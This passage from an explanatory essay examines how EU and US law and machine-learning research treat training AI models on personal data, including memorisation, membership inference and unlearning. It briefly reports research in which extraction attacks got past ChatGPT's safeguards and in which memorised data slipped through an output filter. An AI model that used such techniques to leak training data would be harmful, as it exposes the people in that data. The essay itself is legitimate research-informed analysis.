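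The consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training before it began, and the court refused on 23 May. In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the judges considered legitimate interest the only possible legal ground for the training and found that Meta could rely on it. Meta argued that it needed the posts to adapt its AI to regional customs. The court accepted that training requires large amounts of data that nobody can fully and reliably anonymise, so less intrusive means would not work as well.

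In balancing the interests, the judges acknowledged that the posts could contain sensitive information, including about children and people who had never joined, but they gave more weight to Meta's steps to limit the intrusion. Meta would use only posts that search engines could find, and would remove names, email addresses and postal addresses. Users had known of the plan since 2024 and could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or making them private. Drawing on the search engine ruling, the court also held that the prohibition on using sensitive data would take effect only when a person asked Meta to remove hers. In effect, this replaced the GDPR's opt-in rule for sensitive data with an opt-out for such posts.

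The association also argued that Meta needed users' consent under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms to combine a user's personal data from two of their services unless she agrees. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into a single training dataset. The judges noted that some German scholars would call this combining and that the law aims to stop platforms from gaining such advantages. But they decided that combining means deliberately linking records of the same person, as a user profile does, and that Meta would be adding partly de-identified fragments to an unstructured mass. On this reading, the law protects people from profiles but gives them no say over whether their data is pooled.

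Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta-KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025), a law firm's commentary, treats the court's reasoning as a reference point for any company that wants to train on customers' data. That use calls for some caution because the court was deciding an urgent application after a summary examination and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. The association also challenged only the use of public posts, so the court did not rule on conversations with Meta's AI.

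Meta began training on 27 May 2025. According to Datenschutz Hamburg, the objection form had a field for reasons, but users did not have to fill it in, and an objection took effect once Meta confirmed it. Meta thus offered more than Article 21 strictly requires. But the authority also reported that Meta gave users no way to object to training on their conversations with its chatbot, so they could prevent it only by not using the chatbot. The DPC decided noyb's complaint on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists the case as lost.

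The dispute widened in October 2026 to include Meta's terms on websites connected to business accounts. When Meta deleted the word "train" from these terms, it also limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products. Cole found that the European objection process had separate options for Meta's AI and for third parties. Only people have the right to object, so a photographer in Lisbon whose website carries her name could object to the use of personal data on it, but a furniture company could not object to the use of its product descriptions. Cole also writes, incorrectly, that the GDPR requires explicit consent for the use of personal data. Under such a rule, Meta would have needed a consent form, and the Cologne case would have ended differently.

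### Private messages and AI agents

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) concerns agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Several large technology companies, which the DPC did not name, had planned to train their models on data that the agents extracted from these messages. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, the companies committed not to do so.

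The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and incompatible with the GDPR. Its main worry is about the other people in the conversation. If a friend of Ana's connects an agent to his messages, the agent can read everything Ana has written to him, and she probably does not know it exists. An opt-out would be useless to her, and an opt-in would not help much either, because the company would be asking her friend.

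A categorical rule therefore serves Westin's claim better here than letting one of the two parties choose. People also use email and direct messages to seek what Westin called intimacy.

The DPC was less strict about health and other sensitive data that agents may come across. It told the companies that they may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. It has secured commitments from several of them and is still negotiating. For other data, it reminded people they can opt out and encouraged them to read the companies' policies.

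Such commitments are less secure than a formal decision. The public cannot tell which companies made them or whether those companies keep them, although the DPC has promised further action where necessary. It is also unclear whether the commitments cover messages that Ana's friend copies into a chatbot by hand, since no agent has extracted those from a messaging service.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to discuss new products with companies before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process for doing this, separate from formal inquiries, and reports a significant increase in AI cases between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI. The advantage for people like Ana is that a regulator that intervenes before training can keep their data out of a model, whereas a later fine cannot remove it. The disadvantage is that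 the company and the regulator bargain in private, without the people whose data is at stake.

### The proposal to name AI training in the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part, in force since July 2026, postponed deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. It does not affect whether a developer needs consent. The other part would amend the GDPR, but the EU has not adopted it.

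The Commission wanted to add an Article 88c stating that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes an exception where other EU or national laws explicitly require consent. According to a working paper of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, people would also have an unconditional right to object, and companies would have to be more open about what they do.

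The EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest for AI, so the article looks like a restatement. Its defenders say the restatement is useful because a company that invests in a model wants to know in advance that the law permits it. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported the article, provided that safeguards accompanied it, according to Agence Europe (2026). But in April the member states rejected it in the Council. Agence Europe described the result as final in its headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

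Only a sentence in a recital remained. Recitals are explanatory passages that accompany EU laws. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favoured the Commission's reforms, objected that recitals can influence how courts read a law but do not bind them. In September, industry groups made the same complaint in *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian IT association IVSZ. They argued that a recital does not give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret it differently.

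That month the Irish government, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a new text that leaked. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told the Irish Times that everything people had ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the member states were close to agreement by early October. On 21 October the Council adopted its negotiating position, which restores the article as Article 88bis.

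The two sides disagree about what the new article would allow. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies could use any personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers, because the law would assume that the companies' interest prevails. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) reads the article as permission to rely on legitimate interest under the existing rule, which still requires the company to weigh the person's interests. Cornelißen's reading seems better, because the article refers to that rule and the weighing is part of it. But noyb is right that the article would help companies, because regulators will find it harder to say that a particular company's training fails this weighing once the legislature has named AI training as an acceptable purpose.

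The right to object also seems weaker than in the Commission's version. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right, while the Council refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, under which a person needs grounds and a company can sometimes refuse. But the Council would apply the right to every use of personal data for AI, whatever the company's legal basis. Cornelißen describes a narrow exception for health data and other sensitive data. The data may be in a training set only incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

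Another change in the Council's text could matter more for Westin's claim. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council kept the definition but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If a company gave a developer its users' chats with codes in place of names, and the developer could not tell whose they were, the GDPR would not apply to the developer's use of Ana's chats. The developer would need no legitimate interest to train on them, and Ana could not object.

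Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, focused on this issue in an October 2026 paper. Lawgent, the Swedish law firm that commissioned the paper, reports in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) that he welcomed the withdrawal of the narrower definition but warned that attempts to revive it continue. He thinks that adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection and breach the Charter. He also criticises Article 10 of the AI Act for loosening the limits on new purposes and sensitive data when data is used for training, where he thinks people need those limits most.

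The Council's supporters emphasise costs. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, as saying that the changes will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness. Schrems expects the opposite, because American companies hold far more data than European ones and would gain most from permission to use it.

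Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counted Germany among the supporters. Germany's vote does not show that it wants opt-in, since its government objected mainly to weak protection for trade secrets and had also wanted the effects assessed beforehand. The law has not changed so far. The European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

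### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground before it uses personal data. Most of the state laws instead let a company use ordinary personal data unless the law forbids the use, and they let residents opt out of certain uses, mainly targeted advertising and the sale of their data.

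These opt-outs rarely apply to AI training. If Ana lives in Virginia, she can stop her chatbot company from selling her chats to another developer, but the company is not selling them when it trains its own model on them. Virginia's law also requires a person's consent before a company uses data for purposes incompatible with those it has disclosed. This rule resembles the 1973 principle about new purposes and has the same weakness, because a company can disclose training in its privacy policy from the start. A company that adds training later runs a risk, since the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive.

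For sensitive data, most of these states require opt-in consent. In Virginia, a company needs consent before it processes data that reveals a diagnosis, so it would need Ana's agreement to train on chats about her diagnosis. Colorado and Connecticut add that accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. California instead uses an opt-out, which lets residents limit how companies use their sensitive information. Illinois has one of the strictest opt-in rules in the country, but it applies only to biometric data. A company needs a written release before it scans someone's face. That rule could protect Ana's holiday photographs from a facial recognition system, but it would not stop a company from training a language model on her forum message.

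The American state laws differ most from European law in how they treat public information. European law still protects personal data after publication, which is why Meta had to justify training on public posts. The state laws generally exclude publicly available information from the definition of personal data. California's exclusion covers information that a person has made available to the general public or disclosed to someone without restricting it to a specific audience. Anyone could read Ana's forum without a password, so a developer could argue that her message is not personal data. The opt-in rule for health information would then not apply to it, even though the message is about her health.

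These laws settle the dispute about publication in the developers' favour. They treat people who let strangers read something as having also agreed to let companies do anything with it, which Westin's claim does not support.

Some legislators have begun to address training directly. Since July 2026 Connecticut has required companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. This requirement gives residents no new way to refuse.

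## What remains of a person's data in model weights

After training a model, a developer can delete the dataset and keep only the weights. If the dataset included Ana's forum message, what she can still ask for depends partly on whether the weights retain any of it. Computer scientists can partly measure this, but regulators and courts disagree about what the measurements mean in law.

### What training does with one message

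Suppose Ana's message contains the sentence "My biopsy results came back on Friday." The training software splits it into tokens, here roughly one per word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. "Biopsy" gets the same number in Ana's message as in a medical textbook.

Given the input "My biopsy results came back on", the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it assigns "Friday" a probability of 0.02. The software computes the model's error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the probability had been 1, the loss would have been zero. The software computes the loss for every token in the message and in the many other texts it processes at the same time, then averages the results.

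Next it calculates the gradient, which shows how much the average loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights at once:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ is the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that keeps each step short. Developers use refinements of this rule that also take earlier steps into account. After the step, the model might give "Friday" a probability of 0.0201, and training continues with the next texts.

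Ana's message and the other texts in the same training step together change nearly all of the model's weights slightly, and later texts change the same weights again. A weight that helps to predict "Friday" in her message also helps to predict words in train timetables and restaurant reviews. No weight is therefore specific to Ana, and the developer cannot look up her message in the weights as it could a row in a database.

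Her message may still be recoverable, because the training step made its exact words slightly more likely. This hardly matters for an ordinary sentence, since thousands of other texts push the model the same way. For an unusual sequence, such as a rare surname followed by a phone number, the model has no general pattern to use, so it can predict the number well only if the weights have stored it in some form. Small gains in probability also multiply over a passage. If a model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.5, it will produce the whole passage about once in a million attempts. At 0.95 per token, it will do so more than a third of the time.

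### How much a model can store

A model memorises a training example when its weights store it in a way that lets someone reproduce or recognise it. Researchers test for memorisation mainly in two ways. Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training set. Membership inference means working out whether a text was in the training set, usually from how well the model predicts it.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information a model can store. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any information a model held about a string had to be memorized. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data the researchers added.

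Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. If their estimate holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or an average of 0.002 bits per token. A 200-token forum message would get 0.4 bits, less than the one bit needed to record a yes-or-no answer. Most messages therefore can't remain in the weights in any recognisable form.

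The figure is an average, and models store more about some texts than others. It also comes from models with at most 20 million weights. But the same researchers found a similar pattern with real text. Once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual texts and more about the patterns they shared. When the researchers had carefully removed duplicates and the training set was large enough, they could extract training texts no more often than texts the model had never seen. The successful extractions came from good prediction rather than memory, just as a model that can do arithmetic can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data.

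### What researchers have extracted

Model weights do store some training texts. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just by sending it queries and reading the answers. Carlini and others later showed that larger models memorise more, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026). In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got round ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained training text from it too.

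Newer commercial models have better safeguards, but *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books almost word for word from four such models. Most of the experiments recovered a tenth of the book or less. These results are a poor guide to whether a model can reproduce a forum message, because the web contains many copies and quotations of famous books.

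Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, would reproduce personal information from that data. They checked by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the data, then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that came just before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 per cent. Email addresses were reproduced most often, at nearly 20 per cent in the largest model, while phone numbers were at 3 to 5 per cent.

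The models gave the correct area code about five times as often as the full phone number, and an area code can show roughly where someone lives. Westin's claim covers "to what extent" others learn about a person, so it applies to partial leaks too.

These numbers may overstate what the models had memorised. If a prompt names a person and her employer, a model can often guess her email address, because many companies use the first name, a full stop and the surname. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address or phone number the prompt already revealed. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced about 1 per cent of email addresses and 0.2 per cent of phone numbers. On average, the prompts for the correct email addresses already contained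 90 per cent of the address. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers counted only cases where the prompt revealed little, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

The correction also wrongly excludes addresses that a model memorised but could have guessed. The two studies used different models and data, which may explain part of the gap between 13.6 per cent and 1 per cent. Even so, the findings of Luo and colleagues make it hard to treat every correct email address as proof of memorisation, and Subramani and colleagues did not separate guessed addresses from memorised ones.

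### Repetition, model size and timing

To find out what causes memorisation, researchers need to know exactly how often each text appears in a model's training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *Hubble* by inserting texts themselves, including book passages, chats and invented biographies, between 0 and 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

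Models memorised a text more strongly when the training data contained more copies of it, and the 8-billion-weight model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller dataset, someone who already knew most of its facts could use the larger model to identify a missing one almost every time, but someone who knew only the name did much worse. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation when the dataset was five times larger. Planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised at the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were memorised better than if they had been spread throughout.

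Ana's message probably appeared once, or a few times if other patients quoted it or another site copied the forum. Developers usually remove duplicates, which helps her. A larger dataset also helps, because the more pages a developer scrapes, the less likely the model is to reveal any one of them. A bigger scrape is therefore safer for Ana if Westin's claim concerns only what other people learn, but it wrongs more people if the claim also covers a company's taking and using her words.

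Her chats may be more at risk than her forum message. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger of word-for-word leaks from pretraining is overstated, particularly for texts that a model saw fewer than four times. They consider it real in later training stages, where developers use smaller datasets, repeat them more and often include users' conversations. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that in this kind of training, larger models reproduced more personal data, but repetition explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in which items a model reproduced. A developer that removes duplicates from users' chats therefore cannot assume that the rest are safe.

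### Whether anyone can tell that a text was used

Membership inference asks for less than extraction, since a model may predict a text suspiciously well without being able to recite it. Researchers score a method by the chance that it ranks a text from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Wei and colleagues applied several methods to their 8-billion-weight model, trained on 500 billion tokens. The simplest, which just measures the model's loss on each text, gave these scores:

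| Copies in the training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a text that appeared once, the method did little better than chance, and the best of the other methods reached only 0.57 on the biographies.

A more powerful method does somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models on parts of C4, the public web collection. They knew which models had trained on a given text, so they could learn how a model's loss on a text changes when the text is in its training data. Under realistic training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7 for every model size from 10 million to 1 billion weights. It rose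 from 0.62 to 0.74 for one small model when they halved its dataset and trained on it twice. They also found no correlation between the texts this method detects and those researchers can extract, so a text's result on one test does little to predict its result on the other.

An outsider could hardly afford to repeat this for a large commercial model. Morris and colleagues predict that the simple method would not work on such a model anyway, because it has far more training data per weight. Their formula's predictions were usually close in tests on models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

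This helps Ana if she worries about a stranger discovering that a developer used her message, but it also makes the use hard for her to prove. If a developer trained on her message after she refused, she would be unlikely to detect it from the model. She and any regulator would have to rely on the developer's records of what it collected and used.

### What Ana could object to

A person might care that a model repeats her words, reveals a fact about her, or was trained on a message she wrote. Westin's phrase "communicated to others" fits some of these concerns more closely than the rest.

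If a stranger reads a passage of Ana's message in a chatbot's answer, information about her has reached someone else on any reading of Westin. It is less clear how much the stranger has learned, because Subramani and colleagues prompted the model in their tests with the text that came just before the personal data in the original document, and someone who has that text usually has the rest of the page. But if Ana has since deleted her message, the model may be one of the few places that still hold it, and the chatbot's answer would undo her decision to stop sharing it.

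A model can reveal a fact about Ana without repeating her words. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of the same biography and found that the models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times and the question gave only the person's name, the larger model did better after training on rewordings than on exact copies. In another test, they trained a model on 64 copies of each person's chats, then asked it to match a description of a person to one of ten usernames. It chose correctly 34 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. So if several friends mention Ana's illness in different words, a model could learn about it without memorising any sentence, and a filter that blocks exact quotations would not stop the model from revealing it.

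Whether the model memorized the answer or inferred it from general patterns, the person who asks about Ana's illness receives information about her without her agreement. But her refusal could have prevented this only if the answer came from her own data. Mireshghallah and Li treat inference as a separate kind of privacy incident from memorization. They found that less than 8 per cent of research on AI privacy addresses inference, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered facts about a person.

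If Ana's message only made the model slightly better at understanding how patients write, nobody can learn anything about her from the model. Any complaint she has is then about the developer copying and using her message, not about what the weights contain.

Sometimes the fact that a person's data was used for training is itself revealing. If a hospital trained a model only on messages from its cancer patients, anyone who could show that Ana's messages were among them would learn that she had cancer, even if the model never mentioned her. Membership inference works best on small training sets that the developer goes through several times. This one would be small, and the developer would probably make several passes through it.

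### Whether weights contain personal data in law

European data protection law applies only to personal data. If the weights contain Ana's data, a company needs a legal ground to store, run or share the model, and she can assert rights over the model itself. If the weights do not contain her data, her rights cover only the dataset, users' prompts and the model's answers.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. The weights record relations between fragments of words, and unlike an identity number they do not point to a particular person. On this view, someone who extracts personal data with special effort has not shown that the model stored it in the legal sense. The authority concluded that using a model can be legal even if a company broke the law when training it. People could still exercise their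 rights over the model's answers.

This claim fits Ana's single message well, since the weights most likely hold nothing that anyone could connect to her. But it is hard to reconcile with the experiments if it covers all language models. A model that correctly completes a biography after training on 16 copies of it has stored something about the person, even if no particular weight refers to her. In the same way, an encrypted file can contain information about someone even though it doesn't point to her until it is decrypted.

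The EDPB took a different position that December. In Opinion 28/2024, it held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, and at whether it tested the model against extraction and membership inference. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

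The case-by-case approach matches the evidence better, because memorisation varies with model size, repetition and the kind of data. But the test is demanding because the risk must be insignificant for every person in the training set. A large model that reproduces a few hundred email addresses would fail, even if it held nothing about millions of others. Its failure would not help Ana much. The company would have to follow data protection law when it ran the model, but to assert rights over the weights she would presumably still have to show that they contain something about her. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2025 European paper that reached a similar conclusion to the Board's, that a model can itself count as personal data if extraction makes it reasonably likely that someone could identify a person.

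California settled the general question with Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, which states that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. The test is what a system can do, which avoids the debate about what its weights "contain". Because California law excludes publicly available information, the statute helps Ana more with her chats than with her forum message.

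### Song lyrics in the weights

Courts have dealt with the contents of model weights mainly in copyright cases. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's answers and ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were so long and complex. It concluded that the model's parameters, or weights, embodied the lyrics, and therefore treated the memorised lyrics as copies under copyright law.

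The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the judgment concerned only nine lyrics and was not final, and that the judges had referred to a Hungarian case then pending at the EU's Court of Justice. OpenAI's appeal was still undecided in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the court found six compositions "reproducibly contained" in two versions of Suno's model, which in its view went beyond learning statistical patterns. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in the model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. This judgment is not final either. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, an English court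 had reached the opposite result about an image generator, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

The Munich judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable picture or song. The comparison works for a song that the model can reproduce, but not for most training texts, because a model cannot reproduce them.

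Personal data differs from lyrics in ways that both help and hurt Ana. Copyright protects a particular expression, so a model that only summarised a song's story would probably not infringe. Data protection law covers information, and "Ana had a biopsy" is personal data in any wording. The experiments with reworded biographies therefore matter more for privacy than for copyright. But a model is far more likely to memorise a hit song than a forum message, because songs are widely copied.

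The Suno judgment also shows that a text can be in a model without being easy to extract. GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts to obtain the outputs for each song, so the court rejected the claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public at a time of the user's choosing. It still found that the model contained copies. Under Opinion 28/2024, by contrast, the effort of extraction helps determine whether the model contains personal data at all. If it took 176 prompts to obtain Ana's diagnosis, a company could argue that nobody was reasonably likely to try that many. A regulator could answer that a jealous former partner might, and that software can send 176 prompts in a few minutes.

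How a company distributes the model also matters for Westin's claim. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter phone numbers out of the answers and block people who try to extract training data, though these measures are imperfect. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes research in which a filter stopped every word-for-word copy, yet memorised information still came out in a slightly different style. A company that publishes the weights cannot filter the answers once people run the model on their own computers. If the weights hold something about Ana, the company has passed it on to everyone who downloads them and cannot recall the copies.

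## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Westin's claim includes control over when information reaches others, and he described people as continually adjusting how much they disclose, which suggests that consenting once should not settle the matter for good. Suppose Ana let a company train a model on her chats last year and now withdraws her consent because she is looking for a new job. Under the GDPR she can do this at any time, and Article 17 entitles her to the erasure of her data if the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. But Article 7 provides that a withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, and neither article mentions model weights.

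The company can delete its stored copy, filter the model's answers, adjust the weights or train the model again, in rising order of cost. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights, from suppression, which only makes a model less likely to show certain content.

### Deleting the stored copy

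Deleting Ana's chats from the company's servers and datasets takes little effort. Employees can then no longer read them and later training runs cannot include them, but the existing model's weights do not change. Ana can check that the chats were deleted by asking for a copy of everything the company holds about her, as European law allows, though she has to trust the reply. A regulator could inspect the company's records.

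The company can find Ana's chats because it stores them under her account. Scraped pages about a person are harder to find, since developers rarely organise them by the people they concern. Bogen and colleagues ask which pictures a developer should remove when someone wants hers out of a training set: only those of her alone, family photographs too, or even those where she happens to be in the background. Ana's case raises the same difficulty, because her friend's chats about Ana's treatment also contain Ana's data, and the friend has not withdrawn consent.

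Deletion takes effect with the next model if the company trains it from scratch. If the company continues from the old weights, whatever those weights hold about Ana carries over. The company may also train the new model on answers that the old one wrote. Most of these will have nothing to do with her, but an answer that mentions her illness would put that information back into the training data, where a search of her account would not find it. If the company has published the old weights, deletion does not affect other people's copies.

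### Filtering the answers

A filter is a program that checks users' questions or the model's answers and blocks some of them. It does not change the model's weights, and it creates a new privacy problem because the company has to keep the information it wants to block. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could recognise and remove copies. Similarly, to block answers about Ana's illness, a company would need a list with her name, and also her diagnosis unless it blocked every answer about her.

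A filter that blocked every answer containing her name would also block answers about other people with the same name, while a narrower one would miss an answer that described her without naming her. The company can test the filter by hiring people to try to bypass it, and Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge such measures by how hard the information is to extract. European law already accepts suppression in search engines. In a 2019 right-to-be-forgotten case, the Court of Justice let Google suppress results in its European versions without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

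Filters do not affect weights that the company has published. They help with a second model trained on the first model's answers only if they were already working when the company collected those answers.

A perfect filter would fully satisfy Ana's claim if Westin's "communicated to others" is read narrowly, but not if it is read broadly, because the company would still be using a model built partly from her chats. Bogen and colleagues likewise think suppression may not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is a lack of consent.

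### Adjusting the weights

Unlearning methods change the weights of an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain texts. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training changes the weights by θ ← θ − η∇L, which makes a text more likely. Gradient ascent computes the same gradient on Ana's chats but adds it:

θ ← θ + η∇L

If the model gave "Friday" a probability of 0.02 after "My biopsy results came back on", one step of gradient ascent might lower it to 0.0199. But the same weights help to predict words in train timetables, and the loss has no upper limit, so too many steps ruin the model. Developers therefore often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on texts they want to keep. Another method, negative preference optimisation, makes the unwanted text unlikely while limiting how far the model moves from the original. With task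 vectors, the developer trains a copy of the model on the unwanted texts until it has memorised them, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

These methods take very little computation compared with retraining, but there is no proof that they worked, so researchers have to compare the result with a model that never saw the texts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each author, trained models on them, and tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors did not exist, the researchers knew that the models' knowledge of them came only from this training. The researchers had in mind people much like Ana, such as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

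Maini and colleagues measure forgetting with a ratio that compares the probability the model gives a reworded correct answer with the probabilities it gives several wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios differ from those of a model that never trained on the removed authors. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting, so a method passes if the test fails to detect a difference. This standard is lenient for the easiest task, which has only 40 questions, because tests on small samples often miss real differences. Even so, Maini and colleagues found that none of the four methods they tried unlearned effectively.

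Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *MUSE*, using real texts and models with 7 billion weights. They trained one model on a collection of BBC news articles and another only on the articles they meant to keep, then applied each method to the first model. The table gives some of the results, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the model's text matches the correct text.

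| Model | Continues removed articles word for word | Answers questions about removed articles | Answers questions about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

A good unlearning method would match the model trained without the articles, which still scored 33.1 on questions about them, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. Gradient ascent alone made the model unusable. Combining it with ordinary training brought the score on the removed articles close to that target but halved the score on the articles the model was meant to keep. Task vectors left the model almost unchanged.

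Lee and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell that a model had trained on the removed articles. Only one of the eight methods avoided severe leakage. On the news articles, plain gradient ascent did best, but it had left the model useless. Some methods changed the model too little, and others raised its loss so far that the removed articles stood out. If a model predicts Ana's messages far worse than anyone else's, an outsider can guess that she asked for their removal. The researchers then removed four batches of articles in turn, and the model tended to become less useful with each one. A company that receives withdrawals every week would face the same problem.

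### Whether removed knowledge returns

A model can also regain what it has unlearned if someone trains it further, as companies often do to adapt it to a new task. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned the biosecurity content of medical articles recovered some of it after further training on harmless general text. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all the removed knowledge about hazardous biology returned after 200 training steps with eight texts each. With older methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough to bring it back. The paper's own newer method resisted Wikipedia text better but failed when the further training used related biology papers. A company that still controls the weights can apply the same correction again after each round of training with little computation, but nobody can make the users of published weights do so.

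*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that further training can undo unlearning because existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which are easily restored. Changes to minor components lasted longer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that methods based on gradient ascent "suppress rather than erase" what the model has stored.

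Some evidence suggests that unlearning can last. For *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers removed five topics from a model and then retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 steps, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. However, a model may also relearn little because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this in some models, while two models that still worked regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed subjects.

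These experiments differ in how much they matter for privacy. *BLADE* (2026) retrained models on the answers it had removed. Its method had scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness in one version of the TOFU test, but it still did worse after this retraining. In a similar test, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that its new method slowed the return of the knowledge but did not match a model that had never learned it. Both results suggest that traces of the removed knowledge remain. But Ana has more to fear if training on unrelated text brings her chats back, as the Wikipedia experiment suggests it could, because anyone who retrains a model on her chats already has them.

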